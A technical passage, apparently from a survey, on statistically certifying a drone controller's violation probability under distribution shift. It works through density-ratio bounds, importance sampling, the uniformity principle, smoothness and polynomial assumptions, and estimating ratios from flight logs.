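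The mixture is most useful when the forecast is nearly right. Suppose 99% of flights meet the expected conditions and the other 1% are uniform over the whole box. With narrow tests alone, the ratio is infinite and the slack is about 0.01, ten times the target. With the half-and-half mixture, c is 1.98 and no slack is needed. But if the other 1% are instead concentrated in a different sub-box of the same size, c rises to about 20.

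Failures in the broad half also count against the controller, which brings back an earlier problem. The controller in the earlier example fails only in gales that make up one ten-thousandth of the box. If these gales lie outside the expected site, the broad half of the 27,600 runs would still contain 1.4 violations on average, so the controller would have about one chance in four of completing the campaign without a violation.

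### Separate tests for separate regions

Testing each region on its own avoids this. Divide the box into regions A₁, A₂ and so on, and let ε_i be the violation bound from tests inside A_i. Let c_i be the density ratio when both distributions are restricted to that region. Then

Q(E) ≤ Σ Q(A_i)·c_i·ε_i.

A violation in one region now affects only that region's term, which is small if flights rarely go there.

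The same idea works for overlapping components. In the example with 99% expected and 1% uniform conditions, 15,190 clean narrow runs give a bound of about 0.00091, and 1,375 clean broad runs give a bound of about 0.01. The combined bound is 0.99 × 0.00091 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001. This takes about 16,600 runs in total, while the mixture would need about 27,300. The saving comes from knowing the 99:1 split, which the engineers would have to justify.

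When the engineers don't know the split, testing each site separately takes about as many runs as pooled testing. For the 50 sites, 13,809 clean runs at each add up to 690,450, almost exactly the pooled figure. The engineers don't need to divide β by 50 if they certify either all the sites or none, because a site with a violation probability above 0.001 would have to pass its own 13,809 runs, which happens with probability below β. If they also want to be able to certify the clean sites and drop the others, they must divide β by 50, which raises the requirement to 17,719 runs per site, or about 886,000 in all. I expect most manufacturers would accept the extra 28%, since one violation in a pooled campaign casts doubt on all 50 sites.

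Dividing the box reduces the number of runs only if the engineers can leave some sub-boxes untested. Testing all 1,024 half-range sub-boxes separately takes 14 million runs, the same as one broad campaign.

### Reweighting runs that already exist

Sometimes the engineers learn Q only after the broad test campaign. If new simulations take little compute, the engineers should set the old runs aside and draw 13,809 new conditions from Q, which is enough no matter how narrow the range of conditions at the site is. Reweighting is for tests that are expensive, such as real flights, or impossible to repeat.

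The method, importance sampling, gives each run the weight q(θ)/p(θ). The estimate of Q(E) is the sum of the weights of the violating runs, divided by the total number of runs N. It is correct on average because

∫_E (q/p)·p dθ = ∫_E q dθ = Q(E).

Discarding runs whose conditions never occur at the site can justify accepting a controller that the plain bound rejects. In the campaign for c = 32, gales that never occur at the site caused about 44 violations in 442,000 runs, and all of these violations have weight zero. About 13,800 runs fall within the site's range, and none of them had a violation, so Q(E) is at most about 0.001 with the usual confidence. The number of usable runs is random, but *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) notes in a related setting that this causes no difficulty. The engineers must select the runs by their conditions, without looking at the outcomes.

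If no test in the campaign produces a violation, every term in the estimate is zero. This doesn't guarantee a low violation rate in deployment, so the engineers still need the ratio bound or the exact curve from the previous section.

### How many runs reweighting needs

As before, let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/p) under Q. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that about e^D runs are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates in general, provided ln(q/p) stays close to its average in deployment. With far fewer runs, the sample probably lacks the conditions that make up most of Q. The average weight, which should be 1, is then well below 1 with high probability.

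The table compares e^D with two other measures for tests drawn uniformly from the box. It omits the tiny part of the Gaussian distribution outside the tested range.

| Conditions at the site | e^D | 1 + χ² | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over half the range in five parameters | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Uniform over half the range in all ten | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Density 6x(1−x) in all ten | 3.5 | 6.2 | 58 |
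| Gaussian in all ten, range 10σ | 6,900 | 32,000 | 1.02 million |

The three numbers are equal for a uniform sub-box, where the ratio is constant, but at the Gaussian site e^D is about 1/150 of c.

The figure of 6,900 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. At the Gaussian site, ln(q/p) has a standard deviation of about 2.2, or a factor of nine in either direction. The drone's 13,809 runs are twice 6,900 but still too few. The test condition nearest to the site's mean is typically about 3.4σ away, and about two thirds of the site's flights are closer to the mean than that. A controller could fail on a large share of these flights without failing any of the tests.

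The chi-square column gives a more cautious answer. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, review a bound for the version of the estimate that divides by the sum of the weights instead of N. For any quantity between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is at most 4(1+χ²)/N. They also show that N runs are equivalent to roughly N/(1+χ²) direct draws from Q, a number called the effective sample size. At the Gaussian site, a million broad runs are equivalent to about 31 direct draws.

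Chi-square can be infinite even when D is small. If the wind at the site has the same mean as in the tests but 1.5 times the standard deviation, both c and χ² are infinite, while e^D is only 1.25. The average weight then has infinite variance, although it is usually close to 1. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, concludes that chi-square gives the sharper requirement when it is finite and that the Kullback–Leibler figure is useful when it is not.

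### Rare violations

An error of 0.01 is small for most purposes and useless when the target is 0.001. For rare events, Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore ask that the estimate be accurate relative to Q(E). The required number of runs becomes the exponential of the divergence between P and the deployment conditions that lead to a violation. Written out, it is

(1/Q(E)) · exp(average of ln(q/p) over the violating flights).

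Direct sampling from Q corresponds to a ratio of 1 everywhere, so the second factor is 1 and the formula gives about 1/Q(E) runs. With Q(E) = 0.001 and violations spread evenly over the Gaussian site's flights, reweighting needs about 6.9 million runs where direct sampling needs about a thousand. (Both are scales for a rough estimate. A bound with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ takes more.)

Broad sampling can take fewer runs than direct sampling if the violations lie where the broad tests sample heavily. Suppose the drone fails only in the strongest 0.1% of winds at the site. The formula then gives about 38,000 runs if the engineers sample all ten parameters broadly, but about 13 if they sample only wind speed broadly and draw the other nine from Q. Direct sampling needs more than 13 because only 0.1% of real flights encounter such winds, compared with about 19% of the tests that sample only wind speed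 broadly.

Rare-event simulation deliberately samples near the expected failures. The standard method finds the most likely failing condition and centres the samples there. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) prove that the relative error of this method still grows as the noise shrinks and failures become rarer. They remove this growth by matching the samples to the curvature of the failure boundary. In a test problem with 4,000 random inputs, they estimated probabilities as small as 5 × 10⁻²⁰³.

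The method needs gradients, a smooth failure boundary and one failing condition that dominates the rest. Li and colleagues warn that a poor choice of samples can do worse than direct sampling or even produce infinite variance. A learned controller may well have several unrelated ways to fail, and samples centred on one of them would miss the others. Mixing helps here too, because if half of the conditions come from Q itself, no weight exceeds 2.

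### Checking whether the estimate has settled

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the sample variance, which engineers often use to judge a reweighted estimate, can be small even when the estimate is far off. In their example, each sample is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is the same count for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation remained fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even when the actual error was large. Until the sample includes some of the rare outcomes with large weights, all the observed weights are small, and so is their variance.

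They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and requiring that average to be below a threshold such as 0.01. This check detected the problem in the coin example, but it can also fail. If half of a site's flights carry the same standard parcel in still air, and the broad tests contain no such run, the observed weights may all be about equal and the largest share tiny.

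### Guarantees from weighted tests

An estimate without a confidence bound does not certify anything. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, turn weighted outcomes into a bound by a betting argument. For the drone, it starts with a notional capital of 1. After each run, the capital is multiplied by

1 + ν·(τ − w·v)/c,

where w is the run's weight, v is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and ν is a stake between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier runs. If Q(E) is above τ, the capital shrinks on average, so it reaches 1/β with probability at most β. Reaching 1/β therefore certifies Q(E) ≤ τ.

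In a campaign with no violations, each run at full stake multiplies the capital by 1 + τ/c, so reaching 1/β takes about (c/τ)·ln(1/β) runs. The plain ratio bound needs the same number, so the weights save nothing in this case. They help when there are violations. A violation of weight zero does not reduce the capital, so the 44 gale failures would not stop the drone from passing, but a violation of weight c at full stake wipes out almost all the capital.

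Almeida and colleagues tested the method on a fraud detector that should flag at most 5% of honest transactions, with 95% confidence. They split bank data into three groups by credit risk and treated each in turn as the deployment data. When they ignored the shift, the false alarm rate in the high-risk group was about twice the limit. The weighted method met the limit in nearly all cases, but exceeded it by about 0.25 percentage points in the medium-risk group. It also missed less fraud than rejection sampling did.

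In the second experiment, which used images in six styles, such as photographs and sketches, the method met its error limit for only two styles. Both the method and the plain ratio bound assume covariate shift, meaning that only the frequency of the conditions changes, not what happens under a given condition.

Other recent results give different kinds of guarantees. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves a high-probability bound for a fixed number of weighted samples, which depends on the sum of the squared weights, and also proves a lower bound. In *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, Cai, Jiang and Li (2024) bound the error in coverage by the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, divided by n + 1. Their bound holds on average over calibration samples, so the error in one unlucky campaign can be larger. It is also useless for a narrow site, where many weights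 are zero. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) proves a high-probability guarantee for controllers that keep changing, but only in the limit of many rounds.

### When the weights are estimates

The engineers chose P, so they know p exactly, and any error in the weights comes from q. Errors multiply across independent parameters. If the engineers underestimate the peak density of each of ten parameters by a factor of 1.1, they underestimate c by a factor of 2.6.

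In many applications both densities are unknown. According to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), the dominant strategy is to fit their ratio directly instead of estimating each density and dividing. The paper also warns that a few samples with very large fitted weights can largely determine the result.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) cautions that capping the weights reduces variability but introduces bias. For a violation probability, the slack η from the previous section bounds that bias. Replacing q/p with the smaller of q/p and the cap c lowers the expected estimate by at most η, so adding η restores a valid upper limit. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) gives a method for learning the capped ratio directly from samples when the true ratio is unbounded.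 The method's error bound depends on the cap and on how flexible the fitted functions are.

A more careful approach puts an interval around each weight and uses the worst values in the intervals. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) does this with rejection sampling, but the method needs a constant describing how smooth the densities are, and the paper leaves rigorous estimation of that constant to future work. Almeida and colleagues found no guidance for setting the constant and treated their estimated weights as accurate.

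In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) audit systems that may decline to answer. They want to certify both a low error rate among the answers and a minimum share of questions answered. They prove that if only an upper limit on the ratio is known, no procedure can certify everything that is achievable, however many samples it has. Certification becomes possible again if the conditions are divided into strata in advance and the ratio is assumed to be constant within each stratum.

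Of 1,024 simulated settings, their method certified 583 with exact weights and 8 with weights estimated under the strata assumption, with no violations in either case. A method that plugged in estimated weights produced statistically significant violations in 662 settings.

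## Replacing the ratio by assumptions about shape or smoothness

The factor c cannot be lowered if the violations may lie anywhere, because in the worst case they lie where q/p is largest. If engineers can assume limits on where violations lie, or on how fast performance varies between conditions, they can sometimes drop the factor altogether, even when c is infinite. Random tests cannot fully check these assumptions about the controller.

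### The uniformity principle

A factory makes capacitors with a nominal value of 50 microfarads. Their actual values lie between 30 and 70, but nobody has measured the distribution. Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, assume only that a system's uncertain parameters are independent and that, for each parameter, deviations up and down are equally likely and large deviations are no more likely than small ones. We call a distribution Q with these properties centred. Each parameter could, for example, follow a Gaussian around the nominal value, cut off at the ends of the range, or a uniform distribution over the whole range or its middle part. It could also always equal its nominal value, in which case c is infinite.

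The engineers test uniformly over the box, with the nominal condition at its centre. The safe set is the part of the box outside the violation set E. Suppose that it is convex, so that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and symmetric, so that if a deviation from nominal is safe, the opposite deviation is safe too. Then every centred Q satisfies

Q(E) ≤ P(E).

*The uniform distribution* (Barmish and Lagoa, 1997) proved a result of this kind for the stability of control systems, which the later survey calls the uniformity principle.

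The principle can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. For ten Gaussian parameters, each centred in a tested range 10σ wide, c is about a million, so the drone's original campaign of 13,809 clean runs gives a vacuous bound. If the principle applies, the same runs give a bound of 0.001, plus a slack of 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ for flights outside the range. For a site that is uniform over the middle half of all ten ranges, it reduces the number of clean runs needed for a bound of 0.001 from 14 million to 13,809.

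The proof uses horizontal slices of the graph of each parameter's density. Because the density is symmetric about the nominal value and falls away from it, each slice is an interval centred on that value, and the density is a mixture of uniform densities over such intervals. With independent parameters, Q is therefore a mixture of uniform distributions over centred sub-boxes. Q(E) is an average of the shares of these sub-boxes that E fills, so it cannot exceed the largest share.

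It remains to show that the full box has the largest violating share. Suppose a centred sub-box is widened in one parameter, say wind speed. Each wind speed has a cross-section, which is the set of values of the other nine parameters, within the sub-box, at which the drone is safe. The cross-sections at equal deviations above and below nominal are mirror images, so they have the same volume. By convexity, the cross-section at any smaller deviation contains weighted averages of points from those two. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a basic theorem about volumes, then implies that its volume is at least as large as theirs. Cross-sections therefore never grow with distance from nominal. Widening the sub-box adds cross-sections no larger than those already in it, so the safe share falls or stays the same. Widening each parameter in turn produces the full box, where the violating share is P(E).

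### Safe sets that are less regular

Many safe sets are convex but lopsided. Lagoa and Barmish then keep only the conditions that are safe together with their mirror images. This smaller set is convex and symmetric, so the principle applies to it. A condition falls outside it only if the condition or its mirror image violates the requirement, which under uniform sampling has probability at most 2P(E). So a convex safe set without symmetry costs a factor of 2:

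Q(E) ≤ 2P(E).

They tried this on a chain of four masses with eight uncertain springs and dampers. They estimated from 20,000 samples that, under the worst centred distribution, the system meets a sufficient condition for its gain limit with probability between 0.99 and 0.995.

Convexity is unnecessary if moving any of the parameters closer to nominal never turns a safe condition into an unsafe one. Lagoa and Barmish call such a safe set unirectangular. If a test condition is drawn uniformly and each parameter's deviation from nominal is then shrunk by a fixed factor, which may differ between parameters, the result is a uniform draw from a narrower sub-box. Shrinking keeps every safe draw safe, so the narrower sub-box cannot have a larger violating share.

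Another version allows some dependence between the parameters, but assumes that the density of Q depends only on the distance from nominal and never increases with it. The safe set then only has to be star-shaped, which means that the straight path from any safe condition back to nominal is safe. But the tests must be uniform over a ball instead of a box. In ten dimensions, the largest ball inside the box fills 0.25% of it, so an engineer who reuses tests drawn uniformly from the box must first transfer the bound to the ball, with a density ratio of about 400.

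### A circuit that fails more often with tighter tolerances

If the safe set has none of these shapes, uniform tests can be too optimistic even for a centred Q. Lagoa and Barmish give the example of an amplifier circuit with two uncertain capacitors, whose output must stay within 96.3 volts after a step in the input. The estimated probability of meeting this specification was 0.6912 with both capacitors uniform over their full ranges, but about 0.486 with them uniform over a narrower centred rectangle. More precise capacitors could therefore raise the failure rate from 31% to 51%, because the violation set fills a larger fraction of the inner rectangle than of the full one.

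The first step of the proof still holds for such a circuit because it does not involve the shape of the safe set. This step gives the truncation principle, which lets us find the worst case over all centred distributions by considering only uniform distributions over centred sub-boxes. Each sub-box has one width per parameter, and a width of zero fixes the parameter at its nominal value. For the circuit, Lagoa and Barmish searched over pairs of widths, using 100,000 samples for each pair. They note that searching such a grid becomes intractable with many parameters. Ten widths for each of the drone's ten parameters would give 10¹⁰ sub-boxes to test.

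Assuming that Q is centred does not keep Q(E) small without a further assumption about the shape of the safe set. In the earlier sub-box example, every flight at the site violates the requirement although P(E) is tiny, and this remains true if the site is centred.

### Whether the shape assumptions hold

Bai and colleagues object that safe sets are generally not convex and symmetric. They study performance functions that depend nonlinearly on the parameters, so the safe set need not have a regular shape. For example, a learned controller might oscillate at one combination of sensor delay and payload but fly well on both sides of it, which would make its safe set neither convex nor star-shaped.

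A single violation on the straight path between a safe condition and nominal refutes the assumption that the safe set is star-shaped. Tests cannot confirm the assumption, because broad sampling can miss a small unsafe pocket near nominal for the same reason it can miss a violation at a narrow site.

Lagoa and Barmish's method replaces the assumption with a proof for each sample. After drawing a condition, the engineers run an algorithm that checks whether the whole box between that condition and nominal is safe. The share of draws that pass estimates a lower limit on the probability of safety under every centred Q. Lagoa and Barmish applied the method to a polynomial with 12 uncertain coefficients whose roots determine whether a control system is stable. The coefficients varied about 40% further than a classical theorem guarantees to be safe. Ordinary uniform sampling gave a probability of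 instability of 0.00049. The box check gave an upper limit of 0.00064 for any centred distribution, while a less exact method, based on a convex symmetric part of the safe set, gave 0.0031. The box check was easy to compute here because the same classical theorem can check a whole box of coefficients at once. For a neural controller in a flight simulator, the engineers would need a verification tool that covers a box of operating conditions and the whole flight.

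A convex and symmetric safe set does not help if Q is not centred. Suppose that two parameters range from −1 to 1 and the controller is safe when their sum is between −1.9 and 1.9. Uniform tests give P(E) = 0.0025. If the two parameters are always equal in deployment, and their shared value is uniform over the range, Q(E) is 0.05, twenty times as much, although each parameter on its own has the same distribution as in the tests. At a site where both parameters stay within 0.05 of their upper limits, every run is a violation.

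These conditions are more plausible for production tolerances than for operating sites. Motor strength and drag may well vary symmetrically and independently around their design values, but wind at a coastal town is stronger than the middle of a range chosen for many towns, and it is correlated with gustiness. An engineer could apply the principle to the production parameters alone if the tests draw the other parameters from their distribution at the site and the safe set has the required shape for each fixed value of those parameters.

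### A safety margin that changes at a limited rate

A smoothness assumption places no condition on Q except that deployment stays inside the box. Each simulated flight gives a margin g(θ), which is the drone's smallest distance from any building, minus two metres. A violation means g(θ) < 0. Suppose g changes by at most L metres per unit of straight-line distance between two conditions in the box. The engineers now require a margin of at least γ metres in every test and count anything less as a near miss.

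If some condition θ* violates the requirement, every condition closer to it than

ρ = γ/L

has a margin below γ. The near misses therefore include the whole part of the ball of radius ρ around θ* that lies inside the box. Let M be the smallest probability that this part can have under P. The earlier formula for clean runs, with M in place of ε, gives the number of runs needed. If none of them is a near miss, the engineers can conclude with confidence 1−β that there is no violation anywhere in the box. Q(E) is then zero for every site and also for a single machine with fixed, unknown parameters, where the density ratio gives no bound at all.

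The corners of the box determine M. Around a corner, only one part in 2^m of the ball is inside, so with V_m for the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions,

M = V_m · (ρ/2)^m.

Suppose every test keeps a margin of one metre and L is ten metres over the full range of a parameter, so ρ = 0.1. With three uncertain parameters, M is 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, and about 26,000 runs are enough at β = 10⁻⁶. With ten parameters, M is 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, and the number of runs rises to about 5.5 × 10¹³, which would take a thousand processors more than 1,700 years at one second per run.

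Bai and colleagues describe the same exponential growth for the related task of finding the worst performance over the box to within a given tolerance. They also prove that, among densities of limited steepness, the uniform density needs the fewest samples for this task. Any other density falls below the uniform one somewhere, and the hardest function to test has its peak there.

An engineer who trusts L should test on a regular grid instead of sampling at random. In three dimensions, a grid with nine values per parameter puts every condition in the box within 0.1 of a grid point, so 729 runs can rule out violations with certainty, and no β is needed. In ten dimensions, the same coverage takes sixteen values per parameter, or 1.1 × 10¹² runs. That is about a fiftieth of the number required by random sampling, but still too many to carry out.

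### Combining a known rate with the density ratio

Most operators don't need to rule out every violation. If a small violation probability is acceptable, a known rate can greatly reduce the testing that a finite ratio requires.

Let A be the part of the box that the site uses, and suppose that it stays at least ρ away from the faces of the box. Let E_A be the violations inside A. The near misses include E_A and everything within distance ρ of it. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the m-th root of the volume of this enlarged set is at least the sum of the m-th roots of the volumes of E_A and of the ball. If the tests show that a near miss has probability at most ε, then

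P(E_A) ≤ (ε^(1/m) − ρ·V_m^(1/m))^m,

and there is no violation in A if the bracket is negative. Multiplying the right side by c bounds Q(E).

For a site that is uniform over half the range of each of the ten parameters, c is 1,024. With ρ = 0.1 and no near miss in the original 13,809 runs, P(E_A) is at most 8.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the bound on Q(E) is 0.086. The ratio alone gives 1.02, which is vacuous. Meeting τ = 0.001 takes about 374,000 runs instead of 14 million. For a site that uses a tenth of each range, c is 10¹⁰, and the number of runs needed falls from 1.4 × 10¹⁴ to about 1.3 billion, which takes about two weeks on a thousand processors. One campaign covers every site of that size that is far enough from the faces.

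Smoothness helps because it rules out very small violation sets without near misses around them, and those sets are why the ratio bound requires so many tests. However, the controller must keep the larger margin in every test, so a design that only just clears the buildings will not pass.

### Whether anyone knows the rate for a neural controller

All these numbers depend on L, which is hard to establish for a neural network in a feedback loop. The network itself is not the main obstacle. If each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and sets negative values to zero, the network's output cannot change faster than the product of the layers' largest stretching factors. This limit is finite, though often far above the network's real sensitivity.

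The flight is harder to handle because the network runs thousands of times and each command affects the next sensor reading. If the engineers can prove only that one step magnifies a difference by at most 1%, their bound on the total magnification after 30,000 steps is a factor of about 10¹²⁹. Feedback usually shrinks small differences, but to use this fact, the engineers would have to prove that the closed loop with the trained controller does so under every condition in the box.

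Some tasks have no finite rate. A drone that can pass a building on either side may switch sides after a tiny change in the wind. The closest distance then jumps, even if both routes are safe.

The steepest change between any two tested conditions gives only a lower limit on L, while the argument needs an upper one. The whole campaign can miss a small region where the margin drops sharply, and the argument has to exclude such regions. If L is estimated from the test runs, the claim "no violation in the box" is conditional on that estimate, and a reviewer should see the value of L next to it. Halving ρ multiplies the number of random runs by 8 for three parameters and by 1,024 for ten.

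### Errors that are low-degree polynomials

A polynomial of low degree is much more rigid than a function with a limited rate of change, since its values in one region restrict its values everywhere else. Kalavasis and colleagues use this to transfer an average error when q/p is infinite. Let f be a polynomial of degree d, for example the difference between a fitted formula for the drone's margin and the true margin. Let Q be log-concave, which means that the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Gaussians and uniform distributions over a box qualify. If r is the largest value of the inverse ratio p/q, then

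average of |f| under Q ≤ (2·C·d·r)^d · average of |f| under P,

where C is a constant that does not depend on f, P, Q or the number of parameters.

The proof uses the Carbery–Wright inequality, which implies that a polynomial can be close to zero over much of a log-concave distribution only if its average size is small. Under Q, the probability that |f| is below a level γ is at most C·d·(γ/a)^(1/d), where a is the average of |f| under Q. Under P, this probability is at most r times as large. We choose γ so that the resulting upper bound under P equals 1/2. Then |f| is at least γ on at least half of the test conditions, so its average under P is at least γ/2. Solving for a gives the inequality, with C increased to absorb an extra factor of 2.

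The inverse ratio is finite even when the tests cover only part of what the drone will meet. If the tests are uniform over a region that holds a fraction α of a uniform deployment distribution, r is 1/α, and an error of degree 2 grows by a factor of order 1/α². The two ranges need not overlap, because Kalavasis and colleagues compare both distributions with a third, log-concave one that covers them. If tests range from 0 to 1 and deployment from 2 to 3, using a uniform distribution from 0 to 3 as the third distribution gives a factor of 3^(d+1), apart from the constant.

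In the opposite case, the site covers a narrow part of a broad test range. Then p/q is infinite for test conditions that never occur at the site, so the inequality above gives no bound. Using the broad test distribution as the third distribution gives a finite factor, c(2Cd)^d, but this still depends on c.

Polynomials do help at narrow sites, through a different inequality. Choose a set of basis polynomials Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on that have mean square 1 under uniform tests and whose products with one another average to zero. If f is the sum of a_i·Φ_i, its mean square in the tests is the sum of the a_i². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the value at any single condition:

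f(θ)² ≤ K · (mean square of f under P), where K is the largest value of Φ₁(θ)² + Φ₂(θ)² + … in the box.

*On Nikol'skii inequalities for domains in Rᵈ* (2014) bounds this sum for a cube by products of sums for single parameters. For ten parameters, adding up the terms at a corner gives K = 31 for degree 1, 486 for degree 2, 5,146 for degree 3 and about 271,000 for degree 5. K is the same for every site. For a quadratic, K = 486 replaces a ratio that is 1,024 for a site that covers half of each parameter's range, 10¹⁰ for a site that covers a tenth of each range, and infinite for a single machine.

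Suppose the drone's margin is a quadratic function of the ten parameters, and the engineers fit a quadratic whose root-mean-square error under uniform tests is one centimetre. The error at any condition in the box is then at most √486, or about 22, centimetres. If the fitted margin exceeds this bound at every condition the site can produce, no flight there violates the requirement.

A simulated margin is at best close to a quadratic, so a bound must also account for the difference between them. In *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) do this by taking any polynomial near the true function and including the largest gap between the two over the deployment region. An unsafe pocket that the tests missed makes this gap large, and the fit to the test data does not reveal it. Engineers therefore need a reason to believe that the margin is close to a polynomial everywhere,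 which is as hard to establish for a neural controller as the rate L.

Adcock and colleagues prove that, for holomorphic functions (those smooth enough to extend to complex inputs), the largest error goes to zero as the training data grow. The result needs no density ratio and holds for any test distribution inside a stated region, which may be larger than the training range. The multiplier can still be very large. For polynomials of degree n in one variable, it is at most n·(ω + √(ω²−1))^n when the inputs extend to ω times the training range. With n = 10, this bound is about 840 for ω = 1.1 and 5.2 million for ω = 2. Adcock and colleagues acknowledge that holomorphy is a strong assumption and that their theorems for neural networks apply to networks built by hand to imitate polynomials.

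### Trained networks and yes-or-no outcomes

Kalavasis and colleagues also compared a degree-20 polynomial with a six-layer ReLU network of 110 units. They fitted both to sin(2πx)·sin(2πy), using training points distributed uniformly over a rectangle with x between 0 and 1 and y between −1 and 1. When they plotted both over a square from −5 to 5, the polynomial followed the function for some distance beyond the rectangle, while the network matched it only inside the rectangle. They found the same pattern with a second function and training region.

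They take this as a sign that no similar inequality can hold for neural networks in general, but they leave open whether the networks or something else about the experiment caused the failure. The evidence is contour plots for two functions of two variables. These plots also do not validate the polynomial theorem as a numerical guarantee. The square has 50 times the area of the rectangle, so for a squared error and degree 20 the theorem's factor is at least 50⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁸.

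A more basic limit for safety claims is that a violation is a yes-or-no outcome, and Kalavasis and colleagues point out that nothing like their inequality holds for such outcomes in general. Their example is a threshold that lies outside the training data. For the drone, suppose the tests cover only the lower half of the wind speeds at a site and the controller fails at every speed in the upper half. The inverse ratio p/q is then only 2, and P(E) is zero, but half of all flights at the site violate the requirement.

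## Showing from evidence that deployment satisfies the ratio

To use any bound that depends on the density ratio, the engineers must show from evidence about Q that q(θ) ≤ c·p(θ) for every condition θ, or that the slack is at most η.

Cai and colleagues stress that guarantees for deployment depend on some link between P and Q. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025), a paper on batteries made up of parked electric cars, stresses the same point. Certification methods often don't establish this link. For example, *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) certifies a fixed controller on new tasks from the same distribution as the test tasks, and leaves deployment on differently distributed tasks to future work.

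### Why logs alone cannot show it

Suppose the engineers have logged the conditions of n flights at a site, and the logs look like draws from a smooth density q₀ with a low peak. Consider a second site where K points are drawn from q₀ and then fixed, and each flight takes place at one of them, picked at random. P gives any finite set of points probability zero, so c is infinite for the second site. Allowing slack does not help, because Q puts all its probability on those K points, so η is 1 for every finite c.

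As long as no point comes up twice, the logs from the two sites have the same distribution. The n flights form n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each pair shares a point with probability 1/K, so the probability of a repeat is below n²/(2K). For n = 3,000 and K = 10¹⁰, that is 0.00045. Any procedure that uses only the logs and certifies the smooth site 95% of the time will therefore certify some site with isolated points at least 94.9% of the time. Collecting more logs does not help, because K can always be larger.

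The engineers have outcomes from P but only conditions from Q. This is a standard problem in machine learning, called domain adaptation. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) devotes a section to theorems on when the problem is hard or provably unsolvable. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) proves that if the density ratio is finite, the number of samples needed for learning stays polynomial, though it may be orders of magnitude larger than without a shift. But the theorem assumes a finite ratio, which logs cannot establish.

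The engineers therefore have to assume something about the fine structure of Q. They can assume that q is smooth, for example that it varies by at most a factor of two within any small region, or they can allow any fine structure and assume that it is unrelated to where the controller fails. The second assumption is usually easier to defend. If the K points fall independently of the violation set, the share of points inside the set is close to the set's probability under q₀. With K = 10¹⁰ and a probability of 0.001, the share and the probability typically differ by about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

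Even this weaker assumption can fail. Suppose the drone's electronics deliver sensor readings only at multiples of 10 milliseconds, and the controller oscillates only when the delay is very close to 20 milliseconds. A simulator that draws delays from a continuous range would almost never produce such a delay, but a large share of real flights would. If exact values recur in the logs, the delays may have this kind of structure, and the engineers can give those values their own share of the test runs.

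### Bounding the ratio cell by cell

With an assumption of this kind, a simple procedure turns logs into a value of c:

1. Before looking at the logs, divide the conditions into J cells A₁, …, A_J and compute P(A_j) for each.
2. Count the logs in each cell and compute an upper confidence limit on Q(A_j) that fails with probability at most δ/J. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson limit, the largest Q(A_j) at which a count this low would still have probability δ/J.
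3. Divide each limit by P(A_j) and call the largest quotient c_cell.

With confidence 1−δ, Q(A_j) ≤ c_cell·P(A_j) then holds for all cells at once. This covers whole cells but not an arbitrary violation set E. The remaining assumption is that, within each cell, violations are at most κ times as common in deployment as in the tests:

Q(E ∩ A_j)/Q(A_j) ≤ κ · P(E ∩ A_j)/P(A_j).

Summing over the cells gives Q(E) ≤ κ·c_cell·P(E). The assumption holds with κ = 1 if q/p is constant within each cell. It holds for any violation set if q/p never exceeds κ times its average over the cell.

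Suppose the site differs from the tests only in wind speed and payload mass, while the other eight parameters follow P independently of these two. The engineers divide each of the two ranges into ten intervals, which gives 100 cells with a P-mass of 0.01 each. Of 3,000 logged flights, 150 (5%) fall into the busiest cell. With δ = 0.05, the upper limit on that cell's share is about 6.4%, so c_cell is 6.4. If the engineers can defend κ = 2, then c = 12.8, and ε = 0.001 gives a bound of 0.0128.

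The number of cells is hard to choose when many parameters differ. An empty cell still has an upper limit of about ln(J/δ)/n. With two intervals for each of ten parameters, J is 1,024, and with 3,000 logs an empty cell alone gives a ratio of 3.4. With ten intervals for each parameter, J is 10¹⁰ and the ratio is 8.7 × 10⁷. Reducing that ratio to 10 would take about 26 billion logs.

Coarse cells avoid this but make the bound depend more on κ. For example, a site might be uniform over a tenth of every range and lie inside one of the 1,024 coarse cells. The ratio estimated from the logs would be about 1,024, but the true ratio would be 10¹⁰. κ would therefore have to be nearly ten million, and we couldn't tell this from the cell counts.

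*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* keeps the number of cells small by training a classifier to tell test data from deployment data, then sorting the data into ten bins by the classifier's output. It computes Clopper–Pearson limits for each bin, using the smoothness constant mentioned earlier. In some of its experiments, the task was to give each image a set of labels that omits the true one at most 10% of the time. The calibration images came from six styles, and the deployment images came from only one of those six.

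Without any correction, the error was 14% on sketches and 36% on infographics. Dividing the permitted error by the largest estimated ratio, as the rule τ/c does, kept the error below 10%, but for clip art and infographics it did so by returning all 345 possible labels. The method with binned weights also met the limit, and its sets averaged 26 labels for clip art and 216 for infographics.

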